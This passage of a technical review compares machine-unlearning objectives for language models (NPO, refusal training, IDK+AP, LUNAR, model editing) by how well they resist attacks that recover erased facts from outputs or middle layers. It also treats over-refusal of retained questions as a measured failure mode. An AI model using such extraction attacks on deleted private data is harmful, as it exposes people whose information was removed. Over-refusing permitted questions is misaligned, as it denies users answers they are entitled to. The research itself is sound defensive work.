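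W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start of training, p equals p₀, so W is 1. With β = 1, W is 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and 0.02 when it has a hundredth. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 at a hundredth of the original probability. As β approaches zero, W stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

For a single fact, NPO with β = 1 is nearly the same procedure as fact erasure, which minimises p. W times the gradient of log p is then equal to the gradient of p times 2/(p + p₀), and this multiplier only doubles, from 1/p₀ to 2/p₀, as p falls from p₀ to zero.

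NPO slows the drift away from the original model but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

They then tested both on TOFU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. When the task was to forget 10% of the data, only NPO with a retain loss both reached a forget quality above 0.05, their threshold for meaningful forgetting, and kept most of the model's general performance. Increasing the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, but by 5 forgetting had started to get worse again. They suspect that the retain loss helps the model keep the usual form of an answer while NPO changes the facts in it. These results are good evidence that NPO prevents collapse but weak evidence that the answers are gone, because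 forget quality doesn't measure whether they can be recovered.

The squeezing effect lasts longer under NPO than under gradient ascent because NPO keeps the model intact, including the likely rewordings that gradient ascent eventually destroys along with everything else. Li and colleagues therefore lower the probability of the model's most likely alternatives as well as the original answer, either token by token or by sampling whole answers and adding them to the forget set. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to forget 5% of TOFU, the sampling version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and general performance, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for a retrained model. At 10%, the sampling version and NPO differed by only 0.01.

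Yang and colleagues object that someone still has to choose which alternatives to suppress, and that a poor choice harms both the forgetting and the knowledge worth keeping. This could be a serious problem with short facts. Lowering the probability of "España" after the Seville prompt makes sense, but lowering that of "Portugal" teaches the model nothing useful and might damage what it knows about Porto.

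### How far to push

Fact erasure can make an answer very unlikely without severely damaging the model. When Patil and colleagues applied it to GPT-J with ROME, the average rewrite score was 99.7, but white-box attacks still recovered more than a fifth of the answers.

Lowering the answer's probability further might even help an attacker. In the image-and-text study, Patil and colleagues suggest that fact erasure may lower it so much that the answer becomes easier to detect. For example, if a model is asked which country Seville is in and gives every large European country a plausible probability except Spain, which ranks below "dummy", an attacker could guess what the developer removed.

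This is only a conjecture, and the study's figures don't fit it well. Fact erasure lowered the answer's final probability by 95.6% on average. The objective that resisted the attacks best, which also removes the answer from intermediate layers, lowered it by 99.9%. So a very low final probability doesn't by itself make an answer easy to recover. The contrast between layers may matter more, since the Probability Delta attack detects answers that are likely in the middle of the model and almost impossible at the end. None of the study's attacks searched the final output for suspiciously unlikely answers, so the conjecture remains untested.

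There is firmer evidence that an attacker can tell whether a model has gone through unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to tell each of four models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, from a copy that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity material. They report accuracies above 90% even on prompts unrelated to that material. Training the classifiers requires labelled outputs from both versions of a model, and they don't identify which facts are missing. But an attacker could still use them to find models that may be worth attacking.

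If suppressing an answer too little or too much can reveal it, a natural target is the probability that a model that never learned the fact would give that answer. Zhang and colleagues lend some support to this target by concluding that the treated model's outputs on the forget set should differ moderately from the original model's, rather than as much as possible. Training for the same length on every fact is unlikely to bring them all to the target. Yang and colleagues found that even the best earlier method they examined suppressed some TOFU examples too little and others too much.

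### Calibrated target bands

Yao (2026), in *H2DF*, proposed setting such a target for each example before training. The method measures forgetting by s, the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer. It takes the same measurement on comparable examples outside the model's training data and uses the results to set a band from a to b. The loss is

L = h(a − s) + γ · h(s − b), with h(u) = τ · log(1 + exp(u/τ))

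The function h is close to zero when u is well below zero and close to u when u is well above it. The first term therefore acts like gradient ascent when s is below the band. Its effect fades inside the band, and above the band the second term, with weight γ, brings s back down. In Yao's illustration, a memorised answer starts at s = 0.4 and the band runs from 1.4 to 2.2, so moving s into the band lowers a typical token's probability from 67% to between 11% and 25%.

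The results are modest. On TOFU, Yao used only the lower limit and added retain examples at every tenth step. Over three runs, s ended at 1.53 on the forget set and 1.17 on the retain set. Gradient difference, which used retain examples at every step, reached 1.50 and 1.16. Gradient ascent did more damage to the retain set and varied about four times as much between runs.

A second test used news articles and both limits of the band. The upper limit reduced overshooting. After 40 steps, 30% of the validation examples were above the band, compared with 47% without the limit. But in the full evaluation, only 13% of the forget set ended inside the band, slightly less than the 14% for SimNPO, a variant of NPO with no built-in target. In a run with a different random seed, 93% of the validation examples were still below the band at the end. The erasure was also not very selective. The model's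 score on questions about the forget set fell from 64.1 to 45.8, and its score on questions about the retain set fell from 54.1 to 38.7, a loss of about 28% each.

Yao presents the method as a way to control how strongly a model forgets and does not guarantee that it removes the answers. Yao did not try to recover them with rephrased prompts or from intermediate layers. For short facts, a well-calibrated target may also leave the model open to repeated guessing. A model that had never read about Seville might still give "Spain" a probability of 10% because the name sounds Spanish. If an erased model gave it the same probability, nothing unusual would reveal the answer, but "Spain" would almost certainly be among an attacker's 20 candidates.

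## Training the model to give a replacement answer

In the four-token example, the developer lowered the probability of "Spain" and got "Portugal". To avoid surprises like this, a developer can choose the new answer and train the model to give it. The plainest version is the empty response, which maximises

p(d | x)

where x is the prompt and d is a fixed string that carries no information. Patil and colleagues tried "dummy" and "I don't know" as the string. They describe this as the strategy behind using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies people prefer, to keep chatbots from giving out sensitive information.

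The objective doesn't mention "Spain", so nothing requires the old answer to fall below its rivals.

### Why the old answer can stay second

Take the same four tokens, with logits of 5, 3, 0 and −1, and maximise log p("dummy") by updating the logits directly. A step of size η now has these effects:

- the logit of "dummy" rises by η(1 − p), where p is the probability of "dummy"
- every other logit falls by ηpᵢ

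With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Token | Start | After 5 steps | After 8 steps | After 11 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 87.4% | 18.1% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Portugal | 11.8% | 15.1% | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| piano | 0.59% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.89% |
| dummy | 0.22% | 64.7% | 85.0% | 90.7% |

"Dummy" becomes the most likely token at the fourth step, and "Spain" is second from then on. Each step shrinks the gap between the logits of "Spain" and "Portugal" by η times the difference between their probabilities. The gap falls from 2 to 0.10 in 11 steps, but the reductions get smaller as the two tokens get closer. With a step size of 1, no step can remove more than half of the gap, so "Portugal" never becomes more likely than "Spain". Minimising log p("Spain") for 11 steps put "Spain" in last place at 0.002%. Here it still has 4.4%, and an attacker who took the two most likely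 tokens would recover it.

Like the earlier example, this derivation treats the logits as independent. A real edit changes shared weights, so it may push "Spain" below "Portugal" or leave it further ahead. The derivation also covers only the final layer, so it can't predict how often an attack on the middle layers will succeed.

### False answers

Error injection uses the same objective but replaces d with a specific false answer, such as that Seville is in Italy. It is a common test of model editing, and CounterFact supplies a false answer for every fact. Patil and colleagues include it to show how well an edit can insert false information. They don't propose it as a defence, because wrong answers to sensitive questions are undesirable, since a false phone number, for example, might belong to someone else.

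Gu and colleagues also think a made-up substitute misleads users more than admitting uncertainty does. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that people may believe and repeat the false answer, and that the person who asked for the deletion may then have to reveal the truth to correct it. Imitating a retrained model doesn't avoid the problem. They used GPT-4o to judge a model trained without TOFU's forget set, and GPT-4o classed 74% of the model's answers about the missing authors as hallucinations.

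### Choosing the words

A meaningless string is easy to train and easy to detect, but a user who reads that Seville is in the country of dummy will think the model is broken. "I don't know" is more useful to the user, although it did worse than "dummy" under attack in Patil and colleagues' tests. It is also several tokens long, so its log probability is a sum:

log p("I" | x) + log p("don't" | x, "I") + log p("know" | x, "I don't")

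Only the first term applies to the position where "Spain" would appear. The other two train the model to finish a phrase it could probably finish anyway.

Many developers train the model on a pool of refusals instead of a single refusal. Yuan and colleagues pair each question the model should no longer answer with a refusal chosen at random from 100. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also uses 100, to stop the model from overfitting to a single phrase, and translates them for its tests in other languages. *CURaTE* (2026) uses 229 refusals written by GPT-4o. These pools vary only the replies, and varying the questions may matter more. In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on refusals tends to tie "I don't know" to particular phrasings of a question, so the model often fails to refuse when someone rewords it.

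The most elaborate option is to write a separate refusal for each question. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to write "avoidant" answers, which acknowledge the topic without revealing the fact. When asked for a popular book by the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the model should reply that it has no information on her books and offer *Pride and Prejudice* as a well-known book by someone else. For Seville, the model might reply that it can't tell which country the city is in.

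### Fine-tuning and preference training

The simplest way to train on refusals is supervised fine-tuning, which treats the refusal as the correct answer. If r is a refusal drawn from the pool, the loss is

L_IDK = mean of −log p(r | x) over the forget set

Training the model to give a replacement answer is the same as the empty response method, except that the target string varies. It has the same weakness because the original answer does not appear in the loss.

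DPO, the method from which NPO derives, does include the original answer. The refusal is the preferred reply and the original answer y is the rejected one. Write p for probabilities under the current model and p₀ for those under the original model. The loss is

L_DPO = mean of −log σ(βM), with M = log(p(r)/p₀(r)) − log(p(y)/p₀(y))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and β is a positive constant. M starts at zero and grows as the model shifts from the answer towards the refusal.

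In the four-token example, let "dummy" be the preferred reply and "Spain" the rejected one. M then depends only on the difference between their logits. Each step raises the logit of "dummy" and lowers that of "Spain" by the same amount, leaving the other two unchanged. Once each has moved by 6, their logits have swapped, so "dummy" has a probability of 87.4% and "Spain" is last at 0.22%. Partway through, "Portugal" is the most likely token, so stopping then would leave a wrong answer.

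When training involves shared weights and longer replies, M can grow while the refusal becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the original answer falls faster. This is consistent with the drop in preferred answers that Ren observed.

*Replay What Matters* (2026) first fine-tunes the model to refuse two kinds of prompt: sentences to complete, which resemble the training text, and direct questions about the same material. It then uses reinforcement learning to extend the refusals from these examples to paraphrases and indirect references, so the developer doesn't have to write them all out.

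### When the model refuses too much

A model trained to refuse questions about Seville may start refusing questions about Valencia. According to Yuan and colleagues, this happens because training that makes a refusal more likely after a question about an erased fact also makes it more likely after a similar question about a fact the model should keep.

The usual retain loss does little to stop the model from refusing questions about retained facts, because it only keeps the retained answers probable. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on refusals with such a loss, the original answers kept most of their probability, but word overlap with the right answers fell almost as fast on the retain set as on the forget set, because the model was refusing most questions in both.

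These results can both be true because the probability measure is an average over the answer's tokens, with each token predicted from the correct tokens before it. Training the model to refuse mainly lowers the probability of the first token. In a 20-token answer, that probability could fall to nearly 0 while the other 19 stayed near 1, giving an average of about 0.95 even if the model refused every time.

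Their remedy, answer preservation, penalises refusals on retained questions directly:

L_AP = (1/β) · mean of log(1 + (p(r)/p(y))^β) over the retain set

Here y is the right answer to a retained question and r is a refusal from the pool. The gradient lowers log p(r) and raises log p(y), both with the weight

W = 1 / (1 + (p(y)/p(r))^β)

With β = 1, W is 0.01 when the right answer is 99 times as likely as the refusal, and 0.5 when the two are equally likely. The loss therefore has little effect until the model begins to refuse questions it should answer. The IDK+AP method adds L_AP to L_IDK.

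Yuan and colleagues tested it on facts about real people that Llama-3-8B had learned in its original training. They chose 20 people to forget, 20 others for the retain loss, and 20 more to check for damage. The utility score combines several measures of the model's answers about the third group, and the forgetting score combines similar measures for the people to be forgotten. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

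| Method | Forgetting | Utility on other people | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.61 | 51% |
| Refusals with ordinary retain loss | 0.82 | 0.00 | 25% |
| DPO with ordinary retain loss | 0.86 | 0.00 | 9% |
| IDK+AP | 0.82 | 0.53 | 34% |

Utility is a harmonic mean, which drops to zero if any one of its components does, so a model can score 0.00 without losing everything. The score still reflects severe over-refusal about people nobody asked the model to forget. IDK+AP prevented most of this over-refusal while barely weakening forgetting, but the model still lost a third of its correct quiz answers.

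The protection also depends on what is in the retain set. When the researchers removed TOFU authors a tenth at a time, utility under IDK+AP fell to nearly zero once 90% were gone. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors. The loss was mostly in general knowledge, and adding unrelated examples to the retain set largely fixed it. A developer who erases facts about cities should therefore include some questions on unrelated topics in the retain set, as well as questions about other cities.

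A model trained with IDK+AP may also retain the knowledge it refuses to give. On the largest standard TOFU task, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a forgetting score of 61 out of 100 for IDK+AP alone. Combining IDK+AP with the paper's own method raised the score above 80 and slightly improved utility.

### Redirecting the model's internal activations

The methods described so far train the model's output without constraining its hidden states. *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trains the hidden states instead. A chat model can already decline some questions, and *LUNAR* makes the hidden states for the forgotten questions resemble those for the questions the model declines.

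The method needs a set of reference prompts that the model declines to answer. These can be harmful requests, which trigger its safety training, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. For one middle layer, let m₀(x) be the original MLP's output for prompt x. The difference between two averages gives a direction from the forgotten questions towards the declined ones:

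u = mean of m₀(x) over the reference prompts − mean of m₀(x) over the forget set

Training then fits the new MLP output m(x) to the shifted output on forgotten questions and to the original output on retained ones:

L_LUNAR = mean of ‖m(x) − m₀(x) − u‖ over the forget set + mean of ‖m(x) − m₀(x)‖ over the retain set

If the averages were (2, 1) for forgotten questions and (−1, 4) for declined ones, u would be (−3, 3). For a question about Seville at (2.5, 0.5), adding u would give the target (−0.5, 3.5). The later layers, which don't change, would then process the question much as they process one the model can't answer. The version in *TULIP* (2026) multiplies u by a coefficient to make the shift larger or smaller.

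Training changes only the last matrix in that layer's MLP, the same kind that ROME edits. The matrix's output is linear in its weights, so an exact least-squares solution exists, but Shen and colleagues use gradient descent because inverting a large matrix takes a lot of computation.

The layer is chosen by comparing generated replies with two kinds of text. The replies should be close to a statement that the model lacks the information and far from statements that the question is harmful or unethical. The second condition matters when the reference prompts are harmful requests, because the model could then refuse a question about Seville as dangerous rather than for lack of information. A simpler criterion, the probability that the reply starts with "I", sometimes selected layers that produced strings of repeated "I"s.

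The replies tend to fit the question. When asked for the effective date of an invented contract, the treated Llama-2 replied that it couldn't determine the date and named both companies. A DPO-trained version replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

Shen and colleagues score each method by its distance from the ideal of no word overlap on forgotten questions and full overlap on retained ones, multiplied by 100. Llama-2 scored 7.8 with LUNAR and 22.8 with DPO on the contracts, and 14.9 and 15.2 on TOFU. They attribute part of LUNAR's score on TOFU to refusals that repeat words from the question, many of which also appear in TOFU's reference answers. When they removed single general-knowledge facts from Llama-2, overlap was 0 on the forgotten fact and at least 0.98 on retained ones, with either kind of reference prompt.

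LUNAR can only use refusals the model can already give. Shen and colleagues found that fine-tuned models are often worse at admitting ignorance, and that harmful requests worked better as references for facts learned in fine-tuning. The targets also don't require the layer to discard anything, because adding the same vector to every forgotten question preserves the differences between those questions. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) investigates whether an outsider could use traces of the training to find out which prompts a developer targeted.

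### Writing refusals with model editing

Model editing methods can also use a refusal as the new answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five editing methods with four ordinary unlearning methods. Their main test used 217 questions about real-world facts that the models had learned in their original training, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. They erased 40 of the facts and used others to check what the model retained.

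The strongest editors were AlphaEdit and WISE. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT but restricts each weight change to directions that should not affect preserved knowledge. WISE stores edits in a side memory, which it uses when needed, and leaves the main memory unchanged.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Each figure is the share of the right answer's words that appear in the output. This share was 0.82 before unlearning.

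| Method | Forgotten questions | The same questions reworded | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Preference training | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

AlphaEdit and WISE made the model forget more than preference training did, while preserving much more of its other knowledge. ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model, as their low scores on retained questions show.

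AlphaEdit doesn't lead on every model and dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, it forgot less than preference training, with an overlap of 0.52 on forgotten questions compared with 0.45, although it again retained more. On invented contracts that Llama-2 had learned in fine-tuning, AlphaEdit cut overlap on retained questions to 0.25, while preference training kept it at 0.86. On Mistral-7B, WISE's overlap on retained questions about the real-world facts was only 0.13.

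It is also unclear whether the preference-training baseline used DPO. *Editing as Unlearning* calls it DPO, but the formula in an appendix to the 2025 preprint is a supervised loss on refusals and retained answers, with no comparison between a preferred and a rejected reply. The baseline's results may therefore reflect the effect of supervised training on refusals more than that of DPO.

Low overlap doesn't mean that the model refused, either. The model edited with AlphaEdit replied "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. To get better replies, the researchers had the model write its own refusal for each question before the edit. They told it to mention the things named in the question and gave it three examples, one of which was an apology for not knowing who wrote Harry Potter.

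Twenty people then rated the edited models' replies from 1 to 5. Ratings for how well a reply fitted the question rose from 2.82 to 3.21 for WISE and from 1.89 to 2.12 for AlphaEdit. Trustworthiness ratings rose from 1.88 to 2.01 for AlphaEdit but fell from 3.16 to 2.93 for WISE. These changes are small. Participants also rated only the replies in which they judged the fact to be forgotten, so the before and after ratings may cover different questions.

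Question-specific refusals had a mixed effect on forgetting. In runs with 20 erased facts, overlap on reworded questions fell from 0.21 to 0.10 for AlphaEdit and from 0.56 to 0.48 for WISE, which suggests that these refusals make an edit generalise better. But WISE got worse on the original wording, the prompt it was meant to fix, where overlap rose from 0.26 to 0.46. Refusals that repeat the question probably don't account for all of that rise, because the right answers are short.

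An advantage of refusals over ordinary edits is that many questions can share the same new answer. Joining five questions into one prompt with a single refusal reduced the number of edits from 80 to 16. With this change, ROME kept an overlap of 0.67 on retained questions and only 0.05 on forgotten ones. Joining ten questions at a time made forgetting less effective, raising overlap on the forgotten questions to 0.61.

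The best wording for a target also depends on the editing method. Hossain and Kagal edited Llama-2's answers to a tenth of TOFU's questions, using three methods and three kinds of target. With ROME, the target "dummy" gave a forget quality of 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but general performance fell to 0.15, compared with 0.61 for a model trained without those questions. With false or avoidant answers as targets, the ROME-edited model often produced no output.

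The best combination was a false answer with IKE, which scored 0.25 on forget quality and 0.47 on general performance. But IKE puts examples in the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who can run the model without those examples can still get the original fact.

### Separating forgetting from refusing

Training with a refusal target uses one loss both to remove the fact and to teach the model what to say in its place. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate loss for each purpose, in models that answer questions about images.

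The method removes the fact by applying NPO only to the words that contain it, such as "Jasper Norwood" in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". To teach the refusal, it uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and tells this copy that the information is unavailable. The model being trained writes its own replies and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. If a reply already contains part of the old answer, the teacher tends to complete it, so the method blocks the tokens that would do so and rescales the probabilities of the rest. A third loss, on retained questions, uses a teacher that has been given the right answer.

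A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped giving the forgotten answers in free text when asked about invented profiles. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 49% to 2%, with no loss on the retain set. But 2% is far below chance, and the researchers warn that a model that always ranks the right answer last still encodes it. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell from 62% to 5% on the forget set but only from 61% to 40% on a separate test set, so the forgetting didn't generalise well.

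Yang and colleagues separate the two jobs further by leaving the refusal out of the training targets. They measure how confidently the model responds to a prompt by its energy, −log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ), which is high when the logits vⱼ are low overall. Training pushes questions to be forgotten towards high energy and keeps retained ones lower, and at inference the system refuses if the energy exceeds a threshold. The model therefore doesn't have to learn a stock reply that might spread to other questions. However, someone with the weights could leave out the threshold, and the fact would then be protected only as far as training had removed it.

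## How the objectives compare on attack success and unrelated facts

A developer who wants to erase the fact that Seville is in Spain can lower the probability of "Spain", train the model to say "dummy" or "I don't know", or replace the answer with a false country. Patil and colleagues tested all four options against the same attacks in September 2023, and their main results are unchanged in the version that appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

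### GPT-J edited with ROME

Only one of their experiments includes both empty responses. It used GPT-J and 587 facts from CounterFact, and ROME edited layer 6 separately for each fact. Every attack had a budget of 20 candidates. Head Projection took the four most likely tokens from each of layers 17 to 21, and Input Rephrasing took five samples from each of four paraphrases.

| Objective | Recovered by Head Projection | Recovered by Input Rephrasing | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
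|---|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 22.2% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| "dummy" | 36.8% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| "I don't know" | 54.9% | 32.8% | 3.2 points |
| Error injection | 99.2% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |

Fact erasure protected best against Head Projection. Error injection gave no protection, since the attack recovered about 99% of answers, as it does from a nearly unchanged GPT-J. The objectives ranked in the same order against Probability Delta, the other attack that reads the middle layers, with success rates from 25.4% for fact erasure to 99.8% for error injection.

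The objectives differ less against paraphrases. The tables don't include margins of error, but with 587 facts, chance could produce a gap of about 5 points between two objectives. Fact erasure's 6.2-point lead over "dummy" is therefore probably real. The gaps between the two empty responses (3.8 points) and between error injection and fact erasure (2.7 points) could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy on random facts fell by 1 point at most, so most of the measured damage was to neighbouring facts. Fact erasure damaged these more than twice as much as either empty response did, probably because making "Spain" unlikely for Seville also tends to make it unlikely for Valencia, while making "dummy" likely for Seville needn't affect "Spain" elsewhere. This doesn't explain why error injection, which also doesn't lower "Spain" directly, did the most damage.

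### How much a point of accuracy has to be worth

Fact erasure protects better and "dummy" damages less, so the choice depends on λ, the weight given to lost accuracy. Two objectives have the same combined score when

λ = (A₂ − A₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

where A is attack success, D is damage, and objective 1 has the lower attack success and the greater damage. For fact erasure and "dummy" under Head Projection, using the unrounded figures, this is

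(36.84 − 22.15) / (8.74 − 3.76) = 14.69 / 4.98 ≈ 2.9

Fact erasure is therefore the better choice unless a point of accuracy on neighbouring facts matters more than about 2.9 points of attack success. If the two count equally (λ = 1), fact erasure scores 30.9 and "dummy" scores 40.6, where lower is better. If accuracy counts five times as much (λ = 5), fact erasure scores 65.9 and "dummy" scores 55.6.

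The same calculation for "dummy" and "I don't know" gives a threshold of 18.05 / 0.56, or about 32. Few developers would accept 32 more recoverable facts in every hundred to save one point of accuracy. The threshold is imprecise because the difference in damage is only 0.56 points. If the true difference were 1 point, the threshold would be about 18, which is still high. Error injection is worse than the other three at any λ because it was worst on both measures.

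If the attacker can only send prompts, the relevant figures are those for Input Rephrasing, where the threshold between fact erasure and "dummy" drops to 1.2. So a company that keeps its weights private has a weaker case for fact erasure than one that publishes them. Error injection would score best on this attack for λ below about 1.5, but that advantage is within the noise, and it would still give users false answers.

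Fact erasure's damage to neighbouring facts, which counts against it in this comparison, would mostly not arise if the erased fact were a private person's phone number. Neighbouring facts in CounterFact share the same answer, as with cities that are all in Spain, and hardly anyone shares a private person's phone number. The edit might still harm the model's memory of other phone numbers, which the test doesn't cover.

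These thresholds apply to one edit at a time. Hossain and Kagal made hundreds of "dummy" edits with ROME. Word overlap on TOFU's retained questions was then 0.09, compared with 0.98 for a model trained on those questions alone.

### Other facts, models and editing methods

Patil and colleagues repeated most of the comparison on zsRE, on two other models, and with two other ways of changing the weights, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning (which limits how far each weight can move). The table gives the success rate of Head Projection in each setting.

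| Model and facts | Editing method | Fact erasure | "dummy" | Error injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | ROME | 22.2% | 36.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 39.2% | 67.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 47.5% | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | ROME | 41.4% | 36.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | MEMIT | 42.5% | 88.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | ROME | 35.6% | 28.1% | 99.7% |
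| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | MEMIT | 55.6% | 87.0% | 89.3% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Llama-2, CounterFact | ROME | 15.9% | 62.1% | 64.9% |

Fact erasure did better than "dummy" in seven of the nine settings. The largest gaps, about 46 points each, were with ROME on Llama-2 and with MEMIT on zsRE, where the attack recovered 89% of the answers that "dummy" was supposed to replace.

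Both exceptions involve ROME. On GPT2-XL, "dummy" had lower attack success than fact erasure on all three attacks. It did about half as much damage to neighbouring facts (1.5 points compared with 3.1) but slightly more to random facts (1.3 compared with 1.1). On zsRE, "dummy" had lower attack success under Head Projection, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Probability Delta recovered more answers after "dummy" (59.1%) than after fact erasure (43.8%).

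Error injection is the least predictable objective. With ROME on GPT-J, Head Projection recovered 99% of answers on CounterFact but only 21% on zsRE. Perhaps inserting a false answer of the same type, such as "Italy" for "Spain", leaves the middle layers favouring countries in general. Nobody has tested this, and it wouldn't obviously explain the difference between the two datasets.

MEMIT left more answers recoverable than ROME in nearly every comparison. Patil and colleagues suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make the answer easier to extract. They also note that MEMIT did less damage, so its edits may have been weaker. On CounterFact with GPT-J, the "dummy" edit had a rewrite score of 87.5 with MEMIT and 99.6 with ROME, which supports the second explanation. But on GPT2-XL the score with MEMIT was 99.95 and Head Projection still recovered 87% of the answers, so weak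 edits, at least as measured by the rewrite score, can't be the whole explanation.

Edit strength may also explain part of the difference between objectives. On GPT-J, fact erasure with MEMIT lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 3.3 points, and Head Projection could still recover 39.2% of answers. "Dummy" with ROME lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and the attack could recover 36.8%. The two objectives are almost tied on this attack at roughly equal damage, although the editing methods also differ. "I don't know" with ROME did about the same damage, but the attack could recover 54.9% of answers, so that objective still looks worse.

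The Llama-2 results are the hardest to interpret. Patil and colleagues had to change ROME's settings to get reasonable edits, and even then the rewrite score was about 75 for "dummy" and error injection, compared with 98.5 for fact erasure. The replacement edits were only partly successful, so their high recovery rates are weak evidence of how well a successful replacement would resist recovery. All three objectives also lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 15 to 16 points, which would be unacceptable for most purposes. The break-even formula gives a λ of about 48 in favour of fact erasure, but that number mostly reflects the weaker "dummy" edits.

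Some of the published figures may be wrong. For error injection, the Llama-2 results and the GPT-J fine-tuning results match to two decimal places on paraphrase success, rewrite score and both measures of damage. That is very unlikely for two different models, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Fact erasure and "dummy" also have identical rewrite scores with MEMIT on zsRE, though the scores come from different formulas.

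The paper doesn't give sample sizes for Llama-2 and GPT2-XL. The documentation for its code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Information Deletion Attacks and Defenses* (2023), sets a maximum of 700 facts per model, and most of the percentages for these two models match a whole number of facts out of 700.

### Why "dummy" did better than "I don't know"

The 18-point gap between "dummy" and "I don't know" under Head Projection comes from one experiment with one model, one set of facts and one editing method. Patil and colleagues report the gap without explaining it. Hossain and Kagal chose "dummy" for their edits because of this result and did not retest "I don't know".

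Several explanations are possible:

- The "I don't know" edit was slightly weaker, with a rewrite score of 98.7 compared with 99.6. That leaves about three times as much probability for everything other than the target, though the amount is small in both cases.
- Only the first token of "I don't know" competes directly with "Spain".
- "I" is a common way to start a reply and "dummy" is not. Producing "dummy" may require a larger change to the hidden state, which could disturb more of what the model had stored there.

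All three are conjectures. An experiment could distinguish between them by comparing "dummy" with a one-word refusal such as "unknown", and with a meaningless string the same length as "I don't know".

Gu and colleagues found that the effect of refusal training depended on wording, which could help explain a gap on paraphrases. But the large gap is on Head Projection, which uses the original prompt.

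With other training methods, the wording seems to matter much less. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an end-of-text marker, "I don't know." and "Hello." as replacements and got nearly equal results on three collections of facts. Its method edits an MLP matrix so that the matrix's output for an erased fact has no component in the direction of the original output. This happens whatever the replacement is, which may explain why the string made so little difference. *Unlearning That Lasts* likewise reports complete forgetting with both "No idea" and "Don't know that". Neither comparison used the logit lens, so they don't contradict the result on GPT-J, but they suggest that result may be specific to ROME or to attacks on the middle layers.

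### The same objectives on images

In their image-and-text study, Patil and colleagues tested these objectives on LLaVA-1.5. They built a test set, UnLOK-VQA, from OK-VQA, a collection of questions that require knowledge from outside the picture. UnLOK-VQA has 500 examples, each with a one-token answer that the model knew. In one, the picture shows a cat sitting in a suitcase, the question is what issues someone would have bringing the suitcase on a plane, and the answer is "cat".

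Each example comes with three altered pictures and three altered questions that should still lead to the erased answer. One picture has added noise, one has an irrelevant object that software has repainted, and one is a new picture that an image generator has made from a description of the original. One question has an unrelated opening sentence, one is a paraphrase, and one begins by telling the model that it has access to vast knowledge about the subject.

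The test for damage in each example uses two pictures for which the same question has a different answer, and about four other questions about the original picture, such as whether the suitcase is open. Software generated all this material and people then filtered it. Four graduate assistants later checked a sample of 80 examples and approved more than 90% of the items.

Neighbouring facts in CounterFact have the same answer as the erased fact, whereas neighbouring pictures in UnLOK-VQA are chosen to have a different answer. An edit that made "cat" unlikely for every picture would do well on UnLOK-VQA's neighbouring pictures while ruining the model's ability to recognise cats. The damage figures in the two studies are therefore not comparable, and UnLOK-VQA may understate the damage from fact erasure.

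The edits used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Here the addition was a rank-one change, like a ROME edit, to an MLP matrix in layer 7 of the 7-billion-parameter model. The attack budget was again 20 candidates.

| Measure | Fact erasure | Empty response | Error injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head Projection | 30.0% | 77.7% | 42.3% |
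| Probability Delta | 29.6% | 93.0% | 47.7% |
| Altered picture | 32.0% | 68.2% | 36.6% |
| Altered question | 39.0% | 79.3% | 42.5% |
| Altered picture and question | 45.5% | 78.9% | 48.5% |
| Accuracy lost on random examples | 0.1 points | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| Accuracy lost on other questions | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Accuracy lost on other pictures | 5.9 points | 5.9 points | −6.8 points |

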